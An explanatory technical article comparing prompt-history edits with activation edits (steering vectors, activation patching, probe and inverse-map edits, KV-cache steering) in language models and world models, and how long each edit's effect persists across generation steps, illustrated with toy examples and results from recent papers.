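# Editing a sequence model's history or its hidden activations: which steers later outputs more durably

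## What is being compared when a history edit is set against an activation edit?

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts how an ordered series will continue. The series may be video frames, moves in a board game, or pieces of words, as in the language models behind chatbots. A model that learns to predict how an environment's observations will continue is called a world model. There are two ways to change how a trained model continues a series without retraining it. A history edit inserts, replaces or deletes some of the text, frames or instructions that the model reads. An activation edit leaves that input unchanged and alters the model's activations, which are the vectors it computes from the input. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, draw the same distinction between input-level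 and representation-level interventions, and propose that both work by shifting a model's belief in some underlying concept.

Either edit can change the model's next output. Whether the change lasts beyond that output depends on what the model carries from one step to the next.

### How a model gets from one step to the next

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a position in the sequence. In autoregressive generation, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. A world model that takes its own predicted frames as its next inputs works the same way, and researchers call such a run a rollout. Each output becomes part of the next input, so both errors and corrections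 can spread to later steps.

Most current language models are transformers. At every position a transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, and a stack of layers reads that vector and adds to it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write hᵢ for the vector at position i as it enters a layer, and give the layer's work as two additions:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

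The MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The current position computes a query vector q, and each position it can attend to, including itself, supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The current position then receives an average of the values, with vⱼ weighted in proportion to exp(q·kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the key vector. A position's key therefore determines how much its value counts in the average.

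Since earlier tokens stay the same, so do their keys and values, and programs store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes this cache as a possible target for editing in its own right. In an unedited model, the cache only saves computation, because recomputing from the tokens would give the same vectors. After an activation edit, the cache may hold edited vectors, which recomputing from the tokens would erase.

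Recurrent models keep no such record. They carry one fixed-size vector, the recurrent state, and update it with each new input. They lose any information about earlier inputs that the state doesn't capture.

### The ball that should move right

Suppose a model reads "The ball moves left", followed by the ball's successive positions 9, 8, 7, 6. Without any edit, a competent model continues with 5, 4, 3. An experimenter wants it to continue with 7, 8, 9 instead, as if the ball moved right.

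A history edit changes the model's input. The sentence becomes "The ball moves right" and the positions become 3, 4, 5, 6, and the model processes this new history as usual. The edit can also be partial, such as changing the word but leaving the numbers, or appending a line stating that the ball has turned round. The input then contains conflicting evidence, and experiments on history edits vary a good deal in how much of the old evidence they keep.

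An activation edit leaves the input unchanged. While the model processes the 6, someone alters the residual stream there at some middle layer, so that whatever encodes the ball's direction now indicates rightward motion. If the edit works, the model outputs 7 next, even though the ball still moves left in the input.

A history edit also changes activations, so the two kinds of edit overlap. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take a response that a model wrote under a steering prompt, run it through the model with and without that prompt, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is the activation edit that the prompt produces. For a sycophancy prompt in Llama-3.2-3B, it was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Popular steering methods instead apply the same strength at every position they edit.

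Finding a prompt that reproduces an activation edit is harder. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under assumptions that fit ordinary language models, there is almost surely no prompt that produces exactly the same internal state as steering. Prompts are countable and the space of activations is continuous, so the states that prompts can reach are isolated points in that space. Even if a steering vector is built to land on one of those points, the model's states diverge from the matching prompt's at the next token. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a steered state that is close to a prompted one might still behave much like it.

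Zhu and Zhu give such a result for a single attention head. They show how to shift one existing token so that the head's output equals what an added prompt token would have produced, provided the surrounding vectors stay fixed and some direction changes the token's key but not its value. The outputs match for a family of queries, and for other queries the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that family. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to increase as they added more prompt tokens or steered more positions. They do not claim that the whole model would behave identically, and generation keeps producing new queries for which the match may fail.

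### Three ways to make an activation edit

The commonest method adds a steering vector, a direction in activation space that makes some behaviour or topic more likely:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength. The usual recipe for v is the difference of means. For the ball, a researcher would run the model on many texts in which things move right and many in which things move left, record the activations at the same layer and position, and compute

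v = (mean activation over the rightward texts) − (mean activation over the leftward texts).

Features the two sets share, such as grammar and subject matter, should largely cancel in the subtraction. The vector can still be built in many ways. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) distinguishes vectors taken from the prompt alone, from the prompt and answer together, and from the answer alone. It also varies how the activations are combined into one vector, for instance by averaging over all the tokens of the text. *Steering Awareness* (2025) contrasts a single prompt about a concept with 152 neutral words and does not rescale the resulting vector. Because of these differences, a steering strength of 5 may not be comparable across papers.

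Activation patching copies an activation from another run instead of constructing one. The researcher runs the model on the rightward ball, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position, and writes it into the same place in the leftward run. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) patch world models by replacing an activation with the one the model computes from the real observation. A practical editor would not have that observation, so they use the procedure to measure how much correction a given site in the network can carry and leave it out of their ranking of editing tools.

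The third method goes through a probe, a small model that reads a variable from activations. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, fit a linear probe f(z) = Wz + b to a model's internal vector z and then move z along the probe's own directions towards a target value s*:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z))

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. With α = 1, the edit is the smallest change that makes the probe output exactly s*. For the ball, s* would be a rightward velocity. With a non-linear probe, the edit instead takes 100 small gradient steps towards the target.

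A probe can read information correctly from a model's activations even when editing along the probe's direction has little effect on the output. Brodjian and colleagues trained a transformer on a variant of the board game Othello in which pieces never change colour, so a given square ends up the same colour in every game. Probes read the board without error from both this model and an untrained network, but no edit along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves appreciably. The model did not have to represent colour separately from position, and the probes had found information that it did not use for prediction. A failed activation edit may therefore mean that the editor chose the wrong direction, and only sometimes that the model is hard to change.

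### How often the edit acts

A one-shot edit is made at a single generation step, while a repeated edit is made at every step. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses the term constant steering for applying the same vector at the same strength throughout, and also describes a version whose strength decays as the text goes on. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four placements for the vector: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token only, all output tokens, or all prompt and output tokens. The placement affects how strong the vector can be. That paper's settings for a Gemma model go up to 50 when only the last prompt token receives the vector and up to 3 when every token does. For a Llama model, the limits are 80 and 3.

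Whether a one-shot edit leaves a trace inside a transformer depends partly on the cache. Say someone shifts the vector for the 6 halfway up the network. The layers above compute that position's keys and values from the shifted vector, and if the program keeps them, every later token can attend to them. Zhu and Zhu rely on this when they steer only the final prompt token. Brodjian and colleagues describe a transformer that instead processes its original history again at the next step, so nothing remains of the edit except the output it caused.

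Belitsky and colleagues build their method around that trace. They let the model process the prompt, add steering vectors once to the stored keys and values of one token, and then let generation run:

K* = K + cₖSₖ and V* = V + cᵥSᵥ

Sₖ and Sᵥ are difference-of-means vectors for the keys and values, and the two coefficients c set their strengths. The stated reason for editing only once is that repeated steering can compound. Each addition affects the later layers and future tokens, where the next addition is made on top of it, and these small changes may build up until the text deteriorates. A cached vector passes through no further layers, so the edit stays the same size while later tokens continue to attend to it.

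In a transformer, a history edit stays in the input by default. The model can attend to a system prompt, the instruction placed ahead of a conversation, while writing every token until someone removes the prompt or it falls outside the context window. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares such a prompt with several steering methods over conversations of 20 turns. Comparing a system prompt with a one-shot activation edit would be unfair, because the prompt acts at every step and the edit acts only once. The proper counterpart to a one-shot edit would be an instruction inserted for a single step and then deleted. A repeated edit is a fairer match for a standing prompt, though still not an exact one, because the prompt gets farther from the newest token as the context grows, while the steering vector is applied to that token at full strength.

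The imbalance is smaller in a recurrent model. Once an edit makes the state encode a ball moving right, the model has no stored list of earlier positions that show the ball moving left, so only the model's own updates and later observations can undo the edit.

### Effect now, effect later, and damage

Any comparison of the two edits involves three quantities. The immediate effect is how far the next output moves towards the target. Persistence is how much of that effect remains at later steps. Fidelity is how accurate or intact the output stays apart from the intended change.

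Even within a single step, an edit can have its intended effect and still damage the rest of the output. Brodjian and colleagues score effect and fidelity separately. Their Edit Index covers only the part of the output that ought to change, and runs from −1, where the prediction matches the unedited world, to +1, where it matches the edited one. Their Edit Fidelity compares the error over the whole output with the error of making no edit, so that 1 is a perfect result and 0 is no improvement. In another Othello variant, one without colour changes, they recoloured two pieces to give a board that no game could reach. The best editor scored +0.65 on the index but 0.08 on fidelity, because it changed the predictions for the intended squares and spoiled much of the rest. For free text, where no simulator supplies the right answer, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas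 and colleagues, 2024) measures whether the intended topic appears and, separately, whether the text remains grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Without the second measure, a model that repeated the word "right" endlessly would count as successfully steered.

For persistence, Yao and colleagues let a world model make four predictions, edit it once during the next, and then let it run for eight more steps. Alongside it they run an untouched copy with the same actions and the same random noise. If q(h) is the quality of the prediction h steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100, their two measures are

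immediate gain = average of [q_edited(0) − q_untouched(0)]

sustained gain = average over h = 1 to 8 of [q_edited(h) − q_untouched(h)]

An edited run has to be compared with an untouched copy at the same step, because the untouched copy's accuracy also changes over time. In the paper's opening example, a patch to STORM, a transformer-based world model playing the platform game CoinRun, raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later the edited run had fallen to 70.0%, below its accuracy before the patch, but the untouched run had fallen to 61.3%. The patch was therefore still adding 8.7 points, a little over a third of its original 24.2. Sustained gain is measured in points, not as a share of the original gain, so a strong edit that fades can still score higher than a weak one that lasts.

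A test that stops at the next output would have recorded only the 24.2 points. It would also score the two edits to the ball equally, since both produce a 7. One step later, the model with the rewritten history has 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 before it, and its whole context is consistent. The model with the edited activation has 9, 8, 7, 6, 7, and the last 7 conflicts with a sentence stating that the ball moves left. In a simulated world of moving discs, Brodjian and colleagues found that such a model largely went back to the old path. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) accordingly requires a one-shot edit to a recurrent model not only to change the readout but also to start the intended trajectory, which must be distinguishable from the results of no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

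Measuring only the next output can also understate an edit's later effect. When Yao and colleagues patched DIAMOND, a world model that generates frames by diffusion, on a cart-pole balancing task, the average gain was 5.97 points at the moment of the edit and 9.01 points over the eight steps that followed.

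## What is left of an activation edit after the next output is produced?

In a transformer, a one-shot activation edit can affect later steps by two routes. In the text route, the edit changes the output token, which then becomes part of the input. In the cache route, the edit changes keys and values that later steps can use only while the program keeps the key-value cache.

### Both routes in a two-layer model

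An edit to the residual stream at position t, just after layer k, changes that position's keys and values only in the layers after k. An edit at a higher layer therefore changes fewer of them, and an edit after the last layer can affect later outputs only through the output produced at position t.

In a toy version of the ball model, each residual vector is a single number, negative for leftward motion and positive for rightward. The token "left" enters as −1 and "right" as +1. Each of the model's two layers takes the unweighted average of the numbers at a position and all earlier positions, then adds it to that position's number. After layer 2, the model outputs "left" for a negative number and "right" for a positive one.

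The input is "left left". Layer 1 changes the value at both positions from −1 to −2, and layer 2 changes position 2 to −4, so the third token would be "left". Adding 6 to position 2 between the layers changes its value from −2 to 4. Layer 2 then adds the average of −2 and 4, which is 1, so position 2 ends at 5 and the third token is "right".

The edit stops there. At position 3 the new token enters as +1, and layer 1 adds the average of −1, −1 and 1, which gives 0.67. Layer 2 then averages over all three positions. If the program kept the cache, position 2 still supplies 4, the final number is 0.67 + (−2 + 4 + 0.67)/3 = 1.56, and the model outputs "right" again. If the program recomputed the history, position 2 supplies −2, the final number is −0.44, and the model goes back to "left". Putting the original third token back while keeping the cache isolates the cache route:

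| Case | Third token | Position 2 as layer 2 reads it | Final number at position 3 | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | left | −2 | −4 | left |
| Text route only | right | −2 | −0.44 | left |
| Cache route only | left | 4 | −2 | left |
| Both routes | right | 4 | 1.56 | right |

The text route adds 3.56 and the cache route adds 2. Both are needed to bring the number above zero. The contributions sum exactly only because the toy model is linear.

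The cache route contributes 6/3 because position 2 is one of three positions in the average. With n positions it would contribute 6/n, so under plain averaging the edit's effect would shrink as the text grew. Real attention weights positions unequally, so a later token whose query matches the edited key can give that position most of the weight, however long the text is.

In a deeper network, the trace also spreads to other positions. Position 3's activations already reflect some of the edit by the end of layer 2, so its keys and values in a third layer would too. Each transfer moves the trace up by at least one layer, so the edit can influence layer 1 again only through an output token.

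### Holding the text fixed

Researchers can measure the cache route by giving a real model the same tokens with two different caches. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, asked language models to describe two "zones" with meaningless names, six times each. During the turns for one zone, they added a steering vector for positive or negative feeling at the middle layer. They then switched the vector off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

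Steering changed the model's descriptions, and that text still shifted its choice when Berg and Kaiser reprocessed the finished transcript without steering. The size of the shift was related to the steering strength, and using the original cache shifted the choice further. In another version, the model wrote every description unsteered, and the researchers applied the vector only while the model processed that text to fill the cache. The visible tokens were therefore identical across conditions, but the choice still followed the steering. The cache effect was robust in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

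This edit covered every token of six turns, so it was far larger than a one-shot edit. The result shows that a cache can carry an edit's influence after steering ends, but not how much a single edited position would contribute. In the OLMo-2-32B family, dependence on the hidden trace also varied with training. It was small after supervised fine-tuning and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a later stage that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An altered vector can therefore remain in the cache but have little effect on a model that has not learned to use it.

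### Editing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues call their one-time edit to the cache "cache steering". They built its vectors from pairs of prompts containing example questions. One prompt in each pair included step-by-step reasoning in its answers, mostly written by GPT-4o, and the other gave only the final answers. They took the vectors from the last token of these prompts and applied them, in every layer, to the last token of a new prompt.

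By the time the cache holds that last token, the model has already used it to predict the first word of the answer, so Belitsky and colleagues append a neutral token, such as a line break, and start generation from there. The edit can then affect the first word only through attention to the cache. From the second word on, it can also act through the words already generated.

Cache steering was tested on six models, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA, and PIQA (physical common sense). The clearest effect was on answer length. All six models wrote their longest answers under cache steering. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, averaged 122 tokens without any edit, 162 when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and 291 with cache steering.

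Accuracy changed less. When the models always chose the most likely token, cache steering beat the unedited model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, and beat the step-by-step prompt in 13. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge but lowered it from 68.5% to 67.2% on GSM8K. With random sampling, cache-steered models scored slightly below unedited ones on GSM8K in five of six cases. On a subset of harder mathematics problems, cache steering raised the score of a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 62.7%.

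Belitsky and colleagues also compared cache steering with contrastive activation addition, a repeated edit that adds a steering vector at every new token. Cache steering scored higher in 19 of the 24 combinations. The largest exception was Qwen2-0.5B on GSM8K, where cache steering scored 18.0% and the repeated edit scored 23.8%. However, the repeated edit acted at one middle layer and cache steering acted at all layers, so we can't attribute the higher scores to editing only once. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of persistence, because an edit could last through the whole answer and still lead to a wrong result.

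A smaller experiment suggests how the effect lasts through a long answer. Belitsky and colleagues built vectors for five styles of reasoning and tried each on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. For three of the styles, between 90% and 95% of the answers matched the intended structure, but only 35% and 15% did for the other two. Every answer steered towards analogy opened with "Just like", which makes an analogy the natural continuation even if the cache no longer contributes anything. Under another vector, half the answers repeated the heading "Strategy:" in a loop, which shows that even an edit made only once can be too strong.

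*Knowledge Packs* (2026) compares a cache edit with the corresponding history edit. On 15 coding tasks, changing the stored values shifted code style by 1.93 to 2.47 points, while writing the same instruction into the prompt shifted it by 3.67 to 3.80. The cache edit had a little over half the effect of the written instruction, though the test was small and covered only coding style.

Zhu and Zhu edit the residual stream only briefly, at the last prompt token or at five tokens starting there, and then let the model generate freely. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that came from steering every token. Two of the tasks required the final answer to a mathematics problem to be in a particular format, boxed or plain. The edit came before the reasoning and the formatted answer came after it, so some effect must have lasted through the reasoning. Zhu and Zhu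 say that their experiments can't show whether a hidden state or the generated text carried this effect. In their refusal example, the model wrote "Sorry" after a single edit and went on to refuse, which is consistent with the text carrying it.

They also work out how strong a single edit must be to imitate a longer one within an attention head. If a repeated edit has strength λ at a set S of positions, and aᵢ is the unnormalised attention weight on position i, the matching strength at one position j is

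β* = λ × (sum of aᵢ over all positions in S) / aⱼ

With 128 equally weighted positions and λ = 0.1, β* would be 12.8. The match is approximate because the edit also changes the keys, and therefore the attention weights. Zhu and Zhu tested several strengths on OLMo 3 7B with 128 steered positions, and β* gave the smallest average error. The strength that best matches one head's output may still steer behaviour poorly.

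### A calculation that continues from the edited value

The text route is strongest when each output is the starting point for the next. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built such a task by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. A state consists of a region, which has four values and depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The moves follow the multiplication rules of one of two eight-element groups, D8 (the symmetries of a square) or Q8 (the quaternion group).

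At layer 12 of 28, Shih and colleagues edit the residual stream at the token that records the current hidden bit. They shift it within a 16-dimensional subspace so that it encodes the opposite bit, and leave the written letter unchanged. If s is the written state, s̃ the edited state and m the next move, a model that computes from the edited state should next write m·s̃ instead of m·s.

They first supplied the correct earlier states and measured the edit's effect one step later. The next hidden bit matched m·s̃ in 91% of cases for D8 and 80% for Q8, against about 2% for random edits in subspaces of the same dimension. When they changed the upcoming move, the output changed with it, so the model was computing from the edited state rather than simply being pushed towards a fixed answer. The original model and a version fine-tuned to give only final answers stayed at chance.

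They then let the model write its own trace, edited one token of it, and followed the result over several more states. They kept only the rollouts in which everything the model had written up to the edited token was correct:

| Measure | D8 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that passed the filter | 76.8% | 46.4% |
| Next state follows the edit | 90.2% | 66.0% |
| Persistence score, second state | +0.722 | +0.466 |
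| Persistence score, third state | +0.724 | +0.403 |
| Persistence score, fourth state | +0.702 | +0.402 |
| Final answer follows the edit | 84.5% | 72.3% |

The persistence scores are the differences between the share of rollouts on the edited branch and the share on the original branch. They correspond to about 86% of rollouts on the edited branch at each of the three states for D8, and between 70% and 73% for Q8. The rollouts did not drift steadily back to the original branch in either group. However, the one-step result for Q8 missed the 70% threshold that Shih and colleagues had set in advance, and the filter removed more than half of the Q8 rollouts. These figures describe edits to a model that was tracking the state correctly, and the same edit might have a different effect on a model that was already tracking it incorrectly.

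The edit seems to act through both routes, first attention and then the text. The model writes the letter for the next region before the next hidden bit, but that letter is the same on both branches, so the edit must influence the hidden bit through attention to the edited token. When Shih and colleagues blocked a single attention connection at layer 22, the edit lost 94% of its effect in Q8. In D8 they had to block four connections to remove 69%. Once the model has written the new bit, the edited branch is in the text, and later states can be worked out from the text.

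The arithmetic of the task also keeps the two branches apart. Flipping the hidden bit multiplies the state by a group element z that commutes with every move. So m·(z·s) = z·(m·s), and the branches still differ by exactly that bit after any number of correct moves. A model that recalculated from the starting state and moves, which are still in the prompt, would return to the original branch, but this model had learned to compute each state from the last one it wrote.

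An edit can change an output without creating a state that later computation builds on. Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. On Q8, a function vector produced the target next state in 64% of held-out cases, but at most 13.4% of its energy (its squared length) lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit. In separate language tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish, subtracting the vector a few layers later removed its task-specific effect, so the early layers had not turned it into a state that could persist without it. Those tests tracked the vector across layers rather than across later tokens, so they don't measure how long its effect on a text would last.

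### Whether cached edits build up

If one edit leaves a trace in the cache, repeated edits might leave a growing one. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested this in Qwen3-1.7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Vitenko used a steering vector meant to suppress paragraphs of self-doubt, such as those that begin with "Wait", and added it at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. Each added vector had the same norm as the residual vector.

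The effect persisted as the answers went on. Between the 31st and 50th paragraphs, 0.0% of paragraphs in steered answers began with a marker of doubt, compared with 46.8% in unsteered answers and 43.1% in answers steered with a random vector of the same length. However, the edit was repeated at every paragraph break, so this result can't show how long any single edit lasted.

In a more direct test, Vitenko held the text fixed. The test used 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens), each run through the model twice, once with the edits in the same places and once without them. Vitenko then compared the two probabilities the model gave each token. About 1% of the tokens came directly after an edited break, and for those the median ratio between the probabilities was 793. The edits could reach the other tokens only through the cache, and for those the median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1% of the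 ratios between 0.8 and 1.2.

Vitenko concludes that cached edits did not accumulate. Judging by the same numbers, a single edit appears to have had almost no direct influence beyond the next token, and any longer effect seems to have come from the changed text or the next edit. The remaining 0.9% amounts to about 22 tokens per answer, and a few of those could matter if they fell where the reasoning might have gone another way. The finding applies to sparse edits, and Vitenko notes that edits at every token can make a conversation incoherent within a few turns.

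These results seem to conflict with those of Berg and Kaiser, who found that the cache alone could shift a choice. They steered across whole passages, and their final question offered two arbitrary names, so a small influence could change the answer. Most tokens in a mathematical argument are much more predictable, and the same influence would barely change their probabilities.

### What a one-shot edit needs in order to last

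The evidence suggests that an edit lasts longer when it changes a token that later steps build on. Such a token survives even if the program clears the cache, and it enters the network at the first layer like any other input. An edit can also last through the cache, but only if it comes before the last layer, the program keeps the cache, later tokens attend to the edited position, and training has made the model's outputs depend on what is stored there. The VERS edits met the first two conditions and still had little effect after the next token.

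An edit to make the ball move right is unlikely to last, because a single 7 is weak evidence against a history of leftward motion. An edit would have a better chance in a model trained to write the direction before each position and calculate the next position from it. Making that model write "right" once would add the new direction to the history that the next step depends on.

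## Does rewriting the history make an edit last?

If a single 7 is too little evidence to outweigh a leftward history, an editor could change the history as well. Brodjian and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far, using their simulated discs. A one-shot activation edit mostly faded after one step, but when they also replaced the earlier frames with frames that matched the edit, the effect lasted through a 15-step rollout. However, they made the replacement frames with activation edits, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare the two kinds of edit.

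### Rayworld

The simulated world, Rayworld, is flat and contains two discs. An observer looks into a trapezoid whose width at each depth equals that depth, and which runs from depth 3 to depth 12. Each disc has a radius of 0.5 and moves in a straight line for 40 frames, at a constant speed between 0.05 and 0.12 units per frame. The generator discards any sequence in which a disc would leave the trapezoid or come too close to the other disc, so the discs never bounce or collide.

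The model receives each frame as a row of 128 brightness values, without the discs' coordinates. To produce a frame, the simulator casts 128 rays from the observer. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits (0.4 or 0.8, fixed for each disc), or 0 if it hits neither. Depth appears only indirectly. The rays spread out with distance, so a disc covers roughly 32 rays at depth 4 and 12 at depth 11, and a near disc can hide a far one.

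The simulator's state s has eight numbers, a two-dimensional position and velocity for each disc. It advances and renders that state by

sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ and oₜ = h(sₜ)

where A adds each disc's velocity to its position and h produces the frame oₜ.

The model is a transformer with eight blocks (layers), a residual stream of 512 numbers per position and about 25 million parameters. Brodjian and colleagues trained it on 18 million sequences to predict the next frame. On new sequences its mean squared error was 0.00106, compared with about 0.00080 for the best possible predictor and 0.0726 for one that always outputs the average frame. Poor prediction of Rayworld is therefore unlikely to explain a failed edit.

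### Writing a new position into the activations

An edit in Rayworld teleports one disc to a random position inside the trapezoid, clear of the walls and the other disc, and leaves both velocities unchanged. In the simulator, this overwrites two numbers in s. The transformer has no labelled slot for those numbers, so an editor has to work out which activations would correspond to the new state.

Brodjian and colleagues tried three editors, all acting only at the position of the newest frame. Two are probe edits. The linear one writes at a single layer, and the non-linear one writes at a starting layer and again at each later layer.

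The third editor, the inverse map, reverses the direction of the probe. It is a small neural network g that predicts the activations from the simulator's state:

z* = g(s*)

The training data for the inverse map g were about 1.2 million pairs of ordinary states and their activations, with no edited frames. To make an edit, the experimenter computes g(s*) for the target state s* and replaces the whole residual vector at one layer with the result. The remaining layers then have to turn this new vector into a frame. The probe-based editors instead adjust the existing vector.

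### Scoring the edited frame

Every edit has a known correct answer, because the simulator can make the same teleport and render the next frame. Let o* be the true next frame of the edited world and o the true next frame of the unedited one. Let ô* be the model's prediction with the edit and ô its prediction without. The Edit Index and Edit Fidelity both use root-mean-square error (RMSE), and the changed rays are those that differ between o* and o:

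d_edit = RMSE(ô*, o*) on the changed rays

d_unedited = RMSE(ô*, o) on the changed rays

Edit Index = (d_unedited − d_edit) / (d_unedited + d_edit)

Edit Fidelity = 1 − RMSE(ô*, o*) / RMSE(ô, o*), over all rays

Suppose a frame had only five rays. Without the edit, the next frame is 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, which the model predicts perfectly. After the teleport, the frame should be 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0. The edited model outputs 0, 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0. On the second and fourth rays, its error is 0.2 against the edited world and 0.6 against the unedited one, so the Edit Index is 0.4/0.8 = +0.5. Over all five rays, the error is a quarter of what it was without the edit, so the Edit Fidelity is 0.75. If the edit had also raised the fifth ray to 0.4, the index would still be +0.5, but the fidelity would fall to 0.57.

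Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index reaches +0.4 and its fidelity reaches 0.25. They scored each editor on 1,000 teleports at step 20 of a sequence, and report the setting with the highest index among those that did not make the whole frame less accurate:

| Editor | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.93 | 0 |
| Linear probe | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.16 | 0.04 |
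| Average of the ten nearest training examples | +0.33 | 0.24 |
| Inverse map | +0.59 | 0.66 |

Both probe-based editors failed, although the linear probe explained 87% of the variance in the discs' state and the non-linear probe explained 97%. At full strength, the linear edit made the probe's output match the target position exactly, but the disc in the predicted frame hardly moved. Steering along the directions in which the activations vary with the state did no better, even when applied at every later layer. The best of these attempts scored −0.02.

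The nearest-neighbour editor in the table checks for memorisation. It looks up the ten training states closest to the target and writes the average of their activations. The inverse map did much better, so it was doing more than retrieving similar examples. The inverse map's success was also stable across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in its index.

The inverse map succeeded even though it predicted the model's activations poorly, with an R² of about 0.34 at the layer where it worked best. Its index rose from −0.23 at the input to +0.44 after three blocks and +0.59 after six. Brodjian and colleagues passed each layer's activations directly to the output layer and saw a rough version of the next frame by the third block and most of it by the fifth. They conclude that the inverse map works by writing an approximation of this partly finished frame. If so, the edit is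 closer to inserting a partly finished frame than to changing a stored position.

### Immediate success depends on the environment

An edit must work before it can last, and Brodjian and colleagues found that immediate success varied with the world the model was trained on. The inverse map worked in every version of Rayworld. It scored +0.51 when discs vanished for several frames at a time and +0.81 with only 5 rays and larger discs. It still scored +0.41 in a version where the two discs always moved as a rigid pair during training, even though teleporting one disc broke that rule. Probe-based editing improved when the target was a coarse bin instead of an exact position. With 5 rays and bins matched to what the observer could distinguish, the linear probe reached +0.51 and the non-linear probe reached +0.60.

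In Othello, the rules mattered more. A legal move there must enclose a line of the opponent's pieces, which then flip to the mover's colour. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on random legal games, edited the colour of one piece after 20 moves, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. They then changed the rules in two ways, alone and together. One change let players place a piece anywhere next to one of their own, and the other removed flipping. All three editors worked under the standard rules, only the inverse map worked with the new placement rule, and none worked without flipping:

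| Rules | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The numbers are Edit Indexes. Every row used the same architecture and training, so the differences come from the rules and the games they produce. The failure with adjacent placement and no flipping was partial. There, an inverse map fitted only to positions after 20 moves scored +0.86 at that step and also worked at nearby steps with the same player to move, but it failed at every step where the other player was to move. An activation edit that fails immediately in one environment, or works at only some steps, therefore doesn't show how durable such edits are in general.

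### One step after a one-shot edit

The persistence test used the standard version of Rayworld and 32 teleports. A single inverse-map write gave an Edit Index of +0.61 and an Edit Fidelity of 0.64 on the frame it directly affected, but one step later the index was −0.63. In any single case, an index of +0.61 means the prediction is about four times closer to the edited world than to the unedited one, and −0.63 means roughly the reverse.

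The score of −0.63 suggests that a little of the edit's effect remained, since an unedited prediction scored −0.93 in the main test. However, the two figures come from different steps and different numbers of cases.

Brodjian and colleagues attribute the reversal to the original history, which their transformer processes again at the next step. An edit made at step 20 leaves about 20 frames showing the disc on its old path and one showing it elsewhere. The training data contained no such sequence, because every disc in it moved in a straight line.

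### Building a history that matches the edit

Rewriting the history removes the contradiction. Brodjian and colleagues do this without asking the simulator to render any frames. The simulator supplies only states, and the transformer draws the pictures:

1. Start from the edited state s*ₜ at the edit frame and run the motion backward. The state k frames earlier is s*ₜ₋ₖ = A⁻ᵏ s*ₜ. The other disc keeps its original path.
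2. Keep the first frame of the original history, since the model needs something to start from.
3. Let the model process the frames so far. At the newest position, overwrite its activations with g applied to the counterfactual state for that frame. The model then predicts a frame, which becomes the next frame of the new history.
4. Repeat until the new history reaches the edit frame.
5. Write g(s*ₜ) there, as in the one-shot edit, and let the model run on its own predictions for 15 steps.

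The backward step is simple because the discs never change velocity. Say a disc moves 0.06 units to the right and 0.08 units away from the observer in each frame, and the edit places it on the centre line at depth 8. One frame earlier it would have been 0.06 units left of centre at depth 7.92, and ten frames earlier 0.6 units left of centre at depth 7.2. The rewritten history shows the disc travelling in a straight line to the position where the one-shot edit would have made it suddenly appear.

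After this rewriting, the disc stayed on its new path through the 15-step rollout. Brodjian and colleagues show this in a figure that compares the rollout with the edited world's true continuation, the unedited rollout and the rollout after a single write. They give no Edit Index or Edit Fidelity for the rewritten history, so the result can't be compared numerically with the −0.63. The figure shows that the edit held in the cases pictured, but not how accurately or in what share of all 32.

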